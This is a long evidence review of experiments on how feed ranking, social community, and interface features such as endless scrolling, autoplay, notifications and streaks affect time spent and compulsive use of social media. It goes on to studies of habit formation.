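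The platform's recommender works much like X's. It predicts viewing time, likes and shares, weights them according to the company's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone. During the campaign, from 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small constant to the scores of the reminder clips for a random 10 per cent of users. It did so only between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed very little of what anyone saw.

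Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who had the boost with 100,000 who did not. About 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder clip, against 2 per cent of the second. The 14.75 per cent increase in late-night use is an average over the whole first group, most of whom never received a clip. If the entire effect came from people who received one because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent. Total use rose by 2.18 per cent across the group. It stayed roughly 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign before the increase faded, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

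Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommender had not detected. A recommender that rarely shows someone celebrity videos gets little evidence about whether that person would watch them, so it keeps showing few. The campaign provided that evidence. People watched the clips, so the recommender showed them more of the same and related material.

Several results fit this explanation. After the campaign began, people's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and celebrity entertainment and a smaller share of books and current affairs. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed did not control, stayed the same. The share of celebrity videos also rose most among people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, about whom the recommender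 presumably had the most left to learn.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they received in almost every category, including ones unrelated to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within each category, but they can't rule out that the clips made people like the platform more. People may also watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon, so if the clips kept them up for any reason, the mix of videos in their feeds would shift even if the recommender had learned nothing about them. The share of celebrity videos in the eight weeks after the campaign was only about 2.04 per cent, compared with 2.03 per cent in the control group, which seems a small difference to explain why so many people stayed up.

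If Luo and colleagues are right, a platform can prolong late-night use even while trying to reduce it. The campaign changed which videos people saw but not what the recommender optimized for, so when someone watched a video urging them to go to sleep, the recommender counted it as a sign of interest like any other. This supports the argument that the case against ranking doesn't depend on companies being greedy, although the company also used the campaign to study its recommender, and it earns more when people watch more.

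The experiment does not show how much of the extra viewing was unwanted. Luo and colleagues measured hours of use and did not ask people how they slept or whether they had meant to stay up. The campaign also ran over China's May Day holiday, when many people could sleep late the next morning.

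## Experiments that remove or replace the ranked feed

The simplest way to learn what ranking adds is to switch it off for some randomly chosen users and leave it on for the rest. Platforms and researchers have done this several times, and users without ranking have usually spent less time on the platform. It is harder to tell whether they gained any control over their use, because hardly anyone asked them.

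### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiment took place during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), academics working with researchers at Meta, recruited adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. For three months, a random share of the volunteers saw the newest posts first, while the others kept their ranked feeds. All the volunteers kept their friends, groups and messages, so the experiment tested ranking with the community intact.

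The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that the control group, which had ranked feeds, spent 73 per cent more time than the average US monthly user, while the chronological group spent 37 per cent more. For every 100 minutes the average user spent, the control group therefore spent 173 and the chronological group 137, or about 21 per cent less. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that the chronological group spent 73 per cent less time a day than the control group, but this appears to be a misreading.

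That is still a large effect. Another experiment in the same project offers a useful comparison. Researchers left the ranking on but removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. These people spent 64 per cent more time than the average user, compared with 73 per cent more in the control group, which is a fall of only 5 per cent. Apparently a big change to the feed doesn't have to reduce time by much, so the 21 per cent probably isn't just a reaction to having a familiar feed disrupted. (The matching 73 per cent also suggests that the time figures for the chronological experiment describe Facebook, not Instagram.)

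Part of the fall in time spent may come from what the chronological feed contained. On Facebook, political posts became 15 per cent more common and posts from untrustworthy sources 69 per cent more common, during an election. Some people may have left sooner because they were sick of politics, and might have stayed longer on a chronological feed in a quieter year. Uncivil posts became 43 per cent less common, which could have either increased or reduced the time people spent.

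The volunteers in both experiments also used Facebook far more than average, and in the experiment on reshared posts, only 1.3 per cent of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Heavy users are a reasonable group for studying compulsive use, but light users might hardly notice the change.

### Twitter's and Facebook's own tests

Twitter kept a random group of users on chronological timelines whatever setting they chose. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) compared this group with users who had the ranked timeline by default, and found that ranking increased the minutes people spent on their timelines. They did not disclose the length of the measurement period because the figures were sensitive, so nobody outside the company can convert the result to minutes per day.

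The experiment had already run long enough that the researchers didn't expect novelty to matter much. But they left out people who switched between the two timelines or never visited Twitter during the period. If ranking affects how many people do either, the groups they compared were no longer quite alike.

Their main finding is that comparing users who chose different feeds can be misleading. A small minority of people with the ranked timeline turned it off, and they spent more time on Twitter than those who kept it. This suggests that ranking reduces use, but the experiment found the opposite. Adjusting for characteristics such as account age and number of tweets didn't correct the error. Perhaps the keenest users are more likely to change their settings, or perhaps the people who switched were the few who enjoy Twitter more without ranking. A survey that compared compulsive use among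 people who had chosen ranked and chronological feeds could easily be misleading for the same reasons.

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher all but switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05 per cent of users. The results leaked, and Kantrowitz (2021) reported them in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*. According to the passages quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50 per cent more posts. They saw more posts from groups, and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Yet they spent more time scrolling through the News Feed in search of something interesting. They saw more advertisements as they scrolled, and Facebook made more money.

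This seems to conflict with the fall in time spent in 2020 and with another leaked Facebook document. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever the company disables ranking.

The results may not conflict, because time in the feed is only part of time on Facebook. Techdirt concludes that people spent more time on the site, but the passage it quotes mentions only the feed. People could have scrolled for longer on each visit but visited less often, or spent less time on videos and profiles. They might also have searched hard for good posts in the first few days and then given up, so that a short test would find a rise and a three-month test would find a fall.

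If the leaked account is right, people can spend more time on a feed because it has got worse. A man who has to scroll past forty posts to find his sister's news spends more time on Facebook, but the feed is no harder for him to stop using.

The employee's presentation also points to a problem that affects every experiment of this kind on Facebook. Users have little reason to decline a friend request when ranking will hide most posts from people who turn out to be dull, so they add friends without wanting to see everything those friends post. When researchers switch the ranking off, all those people reappear in the feed. The chronological feeds in these experiments were therefore probably worse than the ones people had before Facebook introduced ranking, when they had a reason to choose their friends more carefully. Some of the fall in time spent may have occurred because friend lists built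 up under ranking work badly without it.

### Random posts on an Indian video app

The largest experiment took place on an app where users hardly know one another. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop in the paper, which has about 200 million users. From February through December 2023, about 2 million of them received random posts instead of their personalised feed, and about 6 million others formed the control group. Users had agreed to such tests in the app's terms and conditions but did not know they were in one. This avoids the main weakness of the Facebook experiment, where people volunteered and knew that researchers were watching.

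The analysis covers 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. In the first month, the average control user spent nearly seven hours on TipTop. People shown random posts spent 35 per cent less time there, or about two and a half hours less a month (five minutes a day). They viewed 35 fewer posts than the control group's 247, a fall of 14 per cent.

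If both figures are right, people also spent about a quarter less time on each post, as one would expect if the posts appealed to them less. But the average user viewed 1,087 posts in December 2022, also in about seven hours, so the two post counts may not cover the same kind of viewing. The fall in time is probably the more reliable figure.

TipTop has ranking but almost no community, since few users follow one another and most never post. The fall in time spent is therefore good evidence that personalised ranking can hold people's attention without much help from friends on the same app.

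However, TipTop users do have a community on WhatsApp. They mostly view greetings and devotional messages, which they often forward in private conversations. A woman who opens TipTop each morning to find a picture to send to her sisters has a social reason to use it. She would probably find a suitable picture in a random feed too, which may be one reason people kept 65 per cent of their viewing time.

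For users in Kalra's experiment, the app replaced the list of numbers it uses to match posts to each person's tastes with random numbers close to those of the average user. This removed the prediction of what each person would like, but the posts were not fully random, because the feed still favoured those that suit a roughly average taste.

Random posts are a worse substitute for a ranked feed than chronological ones, because a chronological feed at least shows posts from accounts the user chose to follow. The larger fall on TipTop (35 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on Facebook) therefore doesn't show that ranking matters more where community is weak. The whole difference could be due to the worse substitute, or to users having less to lose by leaving an app where they have few friends.

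Kalra focused mainly on "toxic" (rude or disrespectful) posts and divided users into five groups by how much of their earlier feed was toxic. The group with the most toxic feeds viewed 23 per cent fewer posts, while the group with the least did not cut down, although their feeds changed more than those of people in the middle. An average fall can hide large differences between people, so the effect on the minority who use an app compulsively could be much larger or smaller than 35 per cent.

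### Removing the whole feed

In *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted* (2020), Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues recruited 58 Oxford students who felt that Facebook often distracted them. For two weeks, a browser extension hid the newsfeed on some of the students' laptops but left messages, groups, events and profiles alone. A second group kept the feed but had to type in why they were opening Facebook, and then got reminders of their answer every few minutes. The control group saw Facebook with a white background instead of a grey one.

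Without the feed, the average visit shortened from 72 seconds to 56, and scrolling fell by 73 per cent. Neither daily time on Facebook nor the number of visits fell significantly, but only 14 students in this group had usable logs, so the study could easily have missed a real fall. However, some students said that they used Facebook about as much as before, and one spent a lot of the time messaging people.

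The reminders worked better. Median time on Facebook fell from 27 minutes a day to 15, and visits from 29 a day to 11, even though the students could still see their ranked feeds. The reminders worked partly because they were annoying. Students also said that having to give a reason interrupted their habit of opening Facebook automatically. When the feed was removed, students kept opening Facebook about as often, so the feed was not the main reason they came back, at least in this small sample.

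This somewhat favours the community explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because hiding the feed also hides friends' posts, which are part of the community. A chronological feed would have kept those posts, though the students, who had a median of 900 Facebook friends, might have found it tiring to read.

Lyngs and colleagues came closest to measuring loss of control, with a student questionnaire that included a score for overuse. The score fell among students without the feed, but by about the same amount among those given only a white background. Taking part in a study of distraction probably made everyone think about their habits.

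Lyngs and colleagues also asked students directly whether the changes had made them feel more or less in control. The white background made no difference, and students without the feed were divided. In interviews, some said it was easier to do what they had come for and then leave. Others worried about missing things, because much of their contact with friends began with something in the feed. More than half of the students without the feed said the change affected how they split their use between their laptop and their phone, where the feed was still available.

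### Switching ranking on

Most of these experiments took ranking away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that also gave ranking to people who had been using the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of users had the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

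Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82 per cent of those who moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who did not move. A combined measure of engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people moved to the ranked feed. It fell by only 0.06 when people moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one, and that fall could be due to chance.

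One possible explanation is that some effects of ranking remain after it is switched off. People who got the ranked feed began to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and would still see posts from those accounts if they later went back to the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches ranking off would not measure this part of ranking's effect.

The evidence for such an asymmetry is weaker for use than for political opinions, which were the main subject of the study. Judging from the published margins of error, the difference between a rise of 0.14 and a fall of 0.06 could easily be due to chance. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more frequent users of X than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences like these, but they point out that people who want more control may both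 choose a chronological feed and react differently when they lose it.

The study relied on participants' reports of their own use, and about 85 per cent said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed. Any effect of the feeds themselves is therefore probably somewhat larger than the measured effect.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | What researchers removed | What replaced it | What remained of the community | What they measured |
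|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: Facebook and Instagram, three months | Ranking | Newest posts first | Friends, groups and messages | Time, activity, content seen, political attitudes |
| Milli and colleagues: Twitter, undisclosed period | Ranking | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Followed accounts, replies and messages | Minutes on the timeline |
| Facebook's internal test, reported by Kantrowitz: length unclear | Nearly all ranking | A largely unranked feed | Friends and groups | Engagement, hidden posts, scrolling time, revenue |
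| Kalra: TipTop, more than ten months | Personalised ranking | Random posts suited to average tastes | Little on the app, but people still shared posts on WhatsApp | Time, posts viewed and shared, use of other apps |
| Lyngs and colleagues: Facebook on laptops, two weeks | The whole newsfeed | Nothing | Messages, groups and events, plus the full feed on phones | Time, visits, scrolling, overuse score, sense of control |
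| Gauthier and colleagues: X, seven weeks | Ranking, or the chronological feed | The other feed | Followed accounts, replies and messages | Self-reported use, politics, wellbeing |

None of these experiments kept the ranking and removed the other people. They can therefore show that ranking adds to use, but not that it matters more than community.

### Why less time is not less compulsion

Suppose a student spends 60 minutes a day on Facebook but would prefer to spend 40. Researchers give her a chronological feed, and her use falls to 48 minutes. If the 12 minutes she cut were ones she used to regret, her unwanted time has fallen from 20 minutes to 8.

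But the new feed might also bury the news from friends that she enjoyed. In that case she might want to spend only 28 minutes a day but still spend 48. She would have lost 12 minutes that she valued and kept all 20 that she regretted. Facebook's logs would record the same 12-minute drop in both cases.

Use of a platform can fall because the platform became easier to put down or because it got worse. The second explanation is plausible here, since people in Facebook's internal test hid many more posts, and random posts on TipTop were by design a poor match for anyone with unusual tastes.

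The 21 per cent fall in time spent is also an average, and it could have come mostly from compulsive users or mostly from everyone else. Facebook's own researchers had found that problematic users spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed than similar users did, and sent far more messages, so switching off ranking might mainly reduce use among people who had no problem. But it might instead have the most effect on compulsive users, if they find it hardest to resist posts chosen to match their interests.

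An experiment can miss a reduction in compulsive use even if it measures wellbeing, which should improve when people regain control of their evenings. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction. But if 5 per cent of users were compulsive, and a chronological feed improved the wellbeing of each of them by half a standard deviation, a substantial benefit, the average across all users would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations. A study of this size could not reliably detect that.

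### Other apps, unchanged friends and short trials

People who spend less time on one app may spend more on others. Iyer reports that participants in the chronological group of the 2020 experiment spent 36 per cent more time on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube than the control group. Over the three months, this came to 2.19 extra hours on TikTok and 5.63 on YouTube, a total of about five minutes a day. Iyer doesn't say whether these were Facebook or Instagram users, so it is unclear how much of the drop in their time on that platform this offset.

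TikTok and YouTube both recommend videos by predicted engagement, so someone who swapped ten minutes of Facebook for ten minutes of TikTok might be getting more ranked content than before. In the TipTop experiment, users with the most toxic feeds also reported spending more time on other platforms.

This makes it hard to predict what would happen if every platform switched off ranking at once. People would no longer have a ranked app to move to, so their time on each app might fall by less than it did in these experiments. Total time on all apps could fall by more, because part of the drop in a single-app experiment is time that moves to other apps.

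The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from people whose own feeds were ranked. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no effect on political attitudes. The same limit applies to compulsive use, because the experiment removed the effect of ranking on what participants read, but not its effect on how many likes their posts got.

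One way round this is to simulate a chronological feed for everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates that engagement would fall by 1.5 retweets per user on average but rise in about a third of months. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people respond, and retweets are a poor measure of time spent, let alone of lost sleep. Still, it suggests that the effect of switching everyone over could depend on what people are discussing.

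TipTop largely avoids the problem of unchanged friends, because its users rarely follow one another and the experiment covered only 1 per cent of them. The people who posted had no reason to change what they did. However, the result is weak evidence about platforms where friends matter.

The length of a trial could also bias its results in either direction. A short trial may underestimate the effect of ranking if people keep opening Facebook out of habit. It may also overestimate the effect, because people who got a chronological feed permanently would have time to improve it by unfollowing the accounts that bored them, and might then spend more time on Facebook again. The two-week trial by Lyngs and colleagues was too short to distinguish these possibilities. Kalra's experiment ran for most of a year, but the 35 per cent fall is for the first month.

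### The missing trial

No trial found for this report removes only the ranking and directly measures whether people lose control of their use. Lyngs and colleagues measured something close to loss of control, but they removed friends' posts along with the ranking, and their groups were tiny.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Stanford, used software to force participants onto either the ranked or the chronological timeline on X, then switched each participant to the other. The study examined news and how users perceived their timelines, but the same method could be used to compare each person's failed attempts to stop under both feeds.

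A trial testing whether a chronological feed reduces compulsive use would have to be large, because most users are not compulsive. If 10 per cent of people have a problem and a chronological feed lowers this to 8 per cent, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. If only 3.1 per cent have a problem, as in Facebook's 2018 survey, they would need about 11,000 in each group to detect the same one-fifth reduction.

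Meta's 2020 project was big enough to test whether feed ranking causes compulsive use. Iyer reports that 193,880 Facebook users consented to take part and that the researchers invited them to complete five surveys. Adding a few questions about lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down might have provided the answer.

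## Endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications

In most of these experiments, people who lost their ranked feed could still scroll endlessly and still got notifications when somebody replied to them. A platform could also keep the ranking but split the feed into pages that users have to click through. Some of the compulsive use blamed on ranking or community could therefore come from the interface.

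### What each feature does

Endless scrolling loads new posts before readers reach the last one, so they never come to a stopping point. Suppose a woman reads an unranked forum in pages of 25 posts and has a one-in-four chance of stopping at the end of each page. She reads an average of 100 posts. If the forum then starts loading posts automatically, and the lack of page ends makes her half as likely to stop during any 25 posts, she reads an average of 200, even though the posts and the people writing them are the same.

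Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it, so people can keep watching without deciding to. Notifications prompt people to open an app they were not thinking about. Visible counts turn other people's approval into a number that everyone can compare. A streak counts the consecutive days on which somebody has used an app. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak going by sending each other photos or videos every day, and they lose it if either misses a day.

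*A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours* (Flayelle, Brevers et al., 2023) sorts these features by the kind of learning they exploit. In "model-free" learning, people repeat what was rewarding before without working out the consequences, whereas in "model-based" learning they consider what they expect to happen, though not necessarily well.

| Feature | Effect on the user | Place in the taxonomy |
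|---|---|---|
| Likes | Reward people unpredictably | Reinforcement schedules (model-free) |
| Push notifications | Prompt people to return | Personalised triggers (model-free) |
| Endless scrolling | Satisfies some curiosity but always promises more | Partial goal fulfilment (model-based) |
| Autoplay | Leaves little time to decide | Interference with deliberation (model-based) |
| Streaks | Make a missed day costly | Not listed |

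Recommendation algorithms are in the same category as push notifications because both use a person's past behaviour to choose what to show. The categories are not entirely firm, since endless scrolling counts as partial goal fulfilment on social networks but as a reinforcement schedule on streaming services. Flayelle and colleagues relied mostly on theory and interviews, and found little systematic research on how these features affect self-control. Experiments that change one feature at a time are better evidence of those effects.

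### Autoplay without a community

In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), Schaffner and colleagues tested autoplay on a service where viewers don't reply to one another and the next video is usually the next episode of the same series. An effect there wouldn't require community or engagement ranking. The researchers recruited 76 moderate to heavy Netflix users in the United States and had a randomly chosen half turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They took viewing times from Netflix's records, which also covered the six months before.

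Turning off autoplay reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made sessions 17 minutes shorter. People took about 24 seconds longer between episodes, but the time between sessions did not change. Autoplay apparently kept people watching once they had started but did not bring them back sooner.

The 21-minute figure is rough because each group had only 38 people, they shared their accounts with about two others on average, and those who had turned autoplay off knew they had. Schaffner and colleagues also excluded anyone who had turned autoplay off in the past, which may have removed the people it bothered most. Most participants had felt in control of their time on Netflix before the study, and afterwards they disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effects. The experiment is good evidence that autoplay can prolong viewing, but not that the extra viewing was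 unwanted.

### Pages and play buttons on TikTok

In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) varied TikTok's endless scrolling and autoplay independently. Twenty people logged in to their own accounts in a laboratory, so they got their usual recommendations. Each person tried four versions of the feed. Some versions interrupted the feed with a "load more" button after a fixed number of videos, and some made people click on each video to play it. After 4 to 12 minutes, a researcher stopped them and asked 11 questions about how much in control they felt.

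| Average score for felt control | Autoplay | Click to play |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| "Load more" pages | 4.75 | 5.20 |

Having to click raised the score by 0.69, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pages raised it by 0.19, which could easily be due to chance. Both changes together raised it by 0.64, less than the sum of their separate effects, but 20 people are too few to say much about an interaction. All four versions used the same ranking, so people's sense of control over a feed can change without any change to the algorithm.

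However, people who start every video themselves may report more control only because they are doing more, even if they don't find it easier to leave. The researcher ended each session, so the study could not show whether anyone would have stopped sooner. Participants also preferred the pages to the clicking, and one reported opening TikTok to be carried along.

People in the TikTok study overestimated the length of their sessions by four and a half minutes on the normal feed, and by a little over three minutes when they had to click on each video. SocietyByte's *From Mindless to Mindful* (2026) repeats the common explanation that endless scrolling makes people lose track of time. People in the study did misjudge the time, but overestimating it ought to have made them stop early.

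### Reminders during a long session

A reminder can put a stopping point back into an endless feed. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) tested one modelled on TikTok's and Instagram's own. For a week, 72 people used an app that covered their screen with a message after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling. Sleepy people were more likely to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it, which makes reminders less promising as a way to protect sleep.

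*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reminder among 104 users of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of scrolling, people got a pop-up suggesting a break, a picture that became harder to see, or a vibration that grew stronger. The visual and vibration reminders intensified for up to three and a half minutes.

The pop-up got people to stop soonest, but those who did not act on it immediately soon rated it worse. Ratings of the fading picture fell less. Among impulsive people, the pop-up worked best, while the type of reminder made little difference to people with low impulsivity. This is mildly encouraging, because impulsive people are more likely to have a problem. But everyone got some kind of reminder, so the study cannot show how much sooner people stopped than they would have without one.

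Stronger obstacles to scrolling can change how people read a feed but also annoy them. In Meinhardt and colleagues' *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024), participants had to react to each post before they could see more. They said they paid more attention to individual posts but found the repetition frustrating.

### Fewer notifications, then more use

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. People who got none had few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

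The result for people without notifications fits the community explanation. Friends can still write when a phone is silenced, so someone waiting for a reply may check more often because nothing will alert them when it comes. Getting notifications in three batches a day gives that person a reason to wait for the next batch.

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) describes a preregistered trial of turning notifications off, in which 205 people let researchers log their phone use. Neither total time on the phone nor the number of times people checked it fell significantly. If most checks begin without a notification, turning notifications off cannot prevent many of them.

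Meta ran a much longer test on Facebook, lasting a year. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), people who got only a few notifications were more satisfied but at first used Facebook less. Their use gradually recovered until they were using Facebook more than people who got the normal number. A test that ended after a few weeks would have led to the opposite conclusion about how notifications affect use.

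The rebound is evidence against the idea that constant notifications keep people on Facebook. It does not show whether fewer notifications reduce or increase compulsive use, because someone who opens Facebook without a prompt may be doing so deliberately or automatically. The group also still received some notifications, presumably including many of the ones people cared about most.

Platforms can also predict which notifications will bring somebody back. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram stopped choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them and began estimating how much difference each one would make to whether they opened the app. Someone who opens Instagram every hour may click on a notification but would have opened the app without it. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications as a result, with no decline in engagement. This probably spared many people pointless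 interruptions, but it also directs notifications towards the people most likely to return because of them, some of whom may be trying to stay away.

### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec makes people wait a few seconds when they try to open an app they want to use less, then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). After the pause, people gave up 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app. Over the six weeks, attempts also fell by 37 per cent compared with the first week. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the chance to back out reduced viewing of video clips most. The delay also reduced viewing, but a message asking people to reflect did not.

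These people had installed the app themselves, and the researchers compared their later use with their use in the first week. People may install such an app when their use is at its worst, so their use might have fallen without it. The research also has a commercial connection, since Riedel founded one sec, which lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority later tested an adapted version of one sec in a six-week randomised experiment with 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. In the first two weeks, when the app only recorded their use, they spent an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media (*Disrupting Social Media Habits*, 2025). For the next four weeks, a "waiting" group had to pause for six seconds each time they opened a social media app. A "planning" group had to choose how long they would stay, and had to complete a small task to stay longer.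 A third group answered two questions about their reasons and feelings on every fifth visit, which made little difference.

| Change from the first two weeks | Visits | Average length of a visit | Daily time | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | −59% | +40% | −36% | No change |
| Planning | −38% | +27% | −31% | No change |

Visits became much less frequent but longer on average. Teenagers may have saved things up for a single visit, or the pause may mainly have prevented quick checks. Preventing quick checks would raise the average even if the remaining visits were no longer than before. For example, if somebody makes six visits of one minute and four of ten minutes, the average is 4.6 minutes. Without the six short visits, it is 10 minutes.

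(The percentages are also only approximate. In the planning group, 38 per cent fewer visits that were 27 per cent longer would reduce total time by 21 per cent, not 31.)

Every group in the experiment received prompts, but use barely changed in the third group, so the season or the novelty of being in a study probably doesn't explain the results. The app tracked only phones, and the researchers could not check that participants had connected every social media app to it. Participants may have shifted some of their use to a laptop or an app that one sec did not cover.

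The waiting group cut their time on TikTok by 42 per cent and on Snapchat by 40 per cent. TikTok depends heavily on recommended videos and Snapchat on messages between friends, and the pause changed neither the videos nor the messages. Easy access therefore seems to add to use whether people come for ranked content or for contact with friends.

The results for compulsive use are mixed. In the planning group, teenagers who scored high for social media addiction cut their use by 38 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for those who scored low. In both the planning and waiting groups, the gap between the last use at night and the first use the next day grew by about 15 minutes, leaving more time for sleep. But the waiting group reported only slightly less overuse, and neither group felt more in control, even though an hour less use a day is a large change.

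Results on perceived control differ between trials. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* cites an earlier field study in which one sec reduced Instagram use and increased perceived control. The difference may be due to the participants. An adult who installs an app to resist Instagram can credit herself when it works, while a teenager who joins a government experiment may see the pause as a rule imposed by someone else.

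A trial of another app, Wellspent, measured problematic use directly. Wellspent lets people set time limits for apps they consider a problem, and shows a full-screen message when they reach a limit. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, people with the app spent less time on their most problematic social media apps than the control group, and their problematic smartphone use improved. But their problematic use of social media apps did not improve significantly, and neither did their confidence that they could control it.

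Reductions don't always last. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, people used features built into their iPhones to cut their screen time, but their old patterns began to return after a few days. The Danish reductions lasted throughout the four weeks of prompts, perhaps because a pause is harder to ignore than a gentle reminder.

### Like counts and streaks

Visible like counts are harder to separate from community than autoplay is, because each like comes from another person. The experiment by Lindström and colleagues varied how many likes people received, but not whether the count was visible. When the count is hidden, people still receive approval, but it is harder for them to compare their posts with other people's.

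Facebook documents leaked in 2021 describe a test in which Instagram hid like counts. People interacted less with posts and advertisements, but teenagers felt no less socially anxious. The fall in interaction suggests that the counts encouraged engagement. It doesn't show that people regained control over their use, because they could have scrolled for just as long while interacting less.

Streaks probably contribute more to failed attempts to quit than to long hours. Maintaining a streak takes one short visit a day, far fewer than the median of 25 times a day that the Danish teenagers opened Snapchat. But a girl with a 200-day streak has to give it up to take a weekend completely off Snapchat, and her friend loses it too. The Taiwanese student who had to kill a MUD character to stop playing faced a similar loss.

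Streaks could also help people stay away if they counted days of abstinence. One sec lists an unfinished experiment on how people behave when they see streaks for days of use and for days of abstinence.

### What arrived with the smartphone

Older online communities had weaker versions of several of these features. Bulletin boards commonly showed callers how many new messages were waiting, and programs for reading Usenet counted the unread articles in each newsgroup. These counts gave people a reason to keep reading, but also a place to stop, because a reader who caught up had nothing new to read, though catching up on a busy newsgroup could take many hours. Readers can't catch up in this way on a feed that adds strangers' posts when it runs out of friends' posts.

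Old dial-up boards also had limits, though these weren't meant to protect users from overuse. Many operators rationed each caller's time because a board with one phone line could serve only one person at once. Callers saw the new-message count only after they had decided to call, whereas push notifications can arrive at any time, even while people are asleep.

Endless scrolling and autoplay also work on desktop computers, but smartphones made every feature available almost anywhere, including in classrooms, where a student in 1990 could not have dialled into a bulletin board. Danish teenagers in secondary education spent 21 per cent of a typical school day, from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., on social media, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority.

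A BBS caller also had to sit down at a computer and wait for a modem to connect, which usually took longer than the six-second pause in the Danish experiment. If that experiment is a guide, the wait would have prevented many short visits but few long ones. Accounts of compulsive use from the 1990s do mostly describe whole nights online rather than dozens of quick checks a day. Smartphones may therefore have added frequent checking as a new form of compulsive use, with or without ranking.

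Researchers could isolate the phone's effect by randomly assigning some people to use their accounts only on a computer, with the same feed, friends and features as everyone else. This group would lose phone notifications as well as the ability to scroll in bed, so a third group would need to keep the apps on their phones with notifications turned off.

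## How repeated use becomes a habit

A teenager who opens Snapchat 25 times a day probably doesn't decide to each time. Psychologists and economists both explain such behaviour as habit. Psychologists stress that a cue can trigger the act even when the person no longer wants the reward it used to bring, while economists mean that past use strengthens the desire for more. Either process can make it hard to cut down, whether ranking or community got the person started.

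### Cues that no longer need a goal

Suppose a man reads Twitter on the bus every morning because he likes the news there. After a few months, sitting down on the bus is enough to bring the app to mind, and people tend to do what has just come to mind unless something stops them. He may then open Twitter even when he had planned to read a book. The cue can also be a notification sound, boredom, stress or the phone itself (Anderson and Wood, 2020, *Habits and the electronic herd*).

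Anderson and Wood illustrate how habit can override intention with an older study of television news, in which college students said how much they intended to watch over the next week and then reported each day whether they had watched. Students with weak habits mostly followed their intentions. Those with a strong habit of watching in a particular place watched about the same amount whatever they had intended. Anderson and Wood knew of no equivalent test for social networks, so the evidence that habit leads people to use these platforms against their intentions is less direct.

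### Frequent posters and likes

If cues take over from rewards, likes should matter less to people who post often. Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, first tested this in the Instagram data that Lindström and colleagues used. More likes predicted a shorter wait before the next post, but mainly among infrequent posters. This test was partly circular, because people who post often have short waits by definition.

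Anderson and Wood then followed 121 Facebook users for a week. Research assistants checked the accounts about every 15 minutes, so they knew which reactions had arrived before each new post. Among people with weak posting habits, about eight extra positive reactions to a post shortened the wait before the next post by roughly 29 per cent. Among people with strong habits, extra reactions made no clear difference. When Anderson and Wood measured habit by past posting frequency instead of a questionnaire, the effect on infrequent posters was smaller and could have been due to chance.

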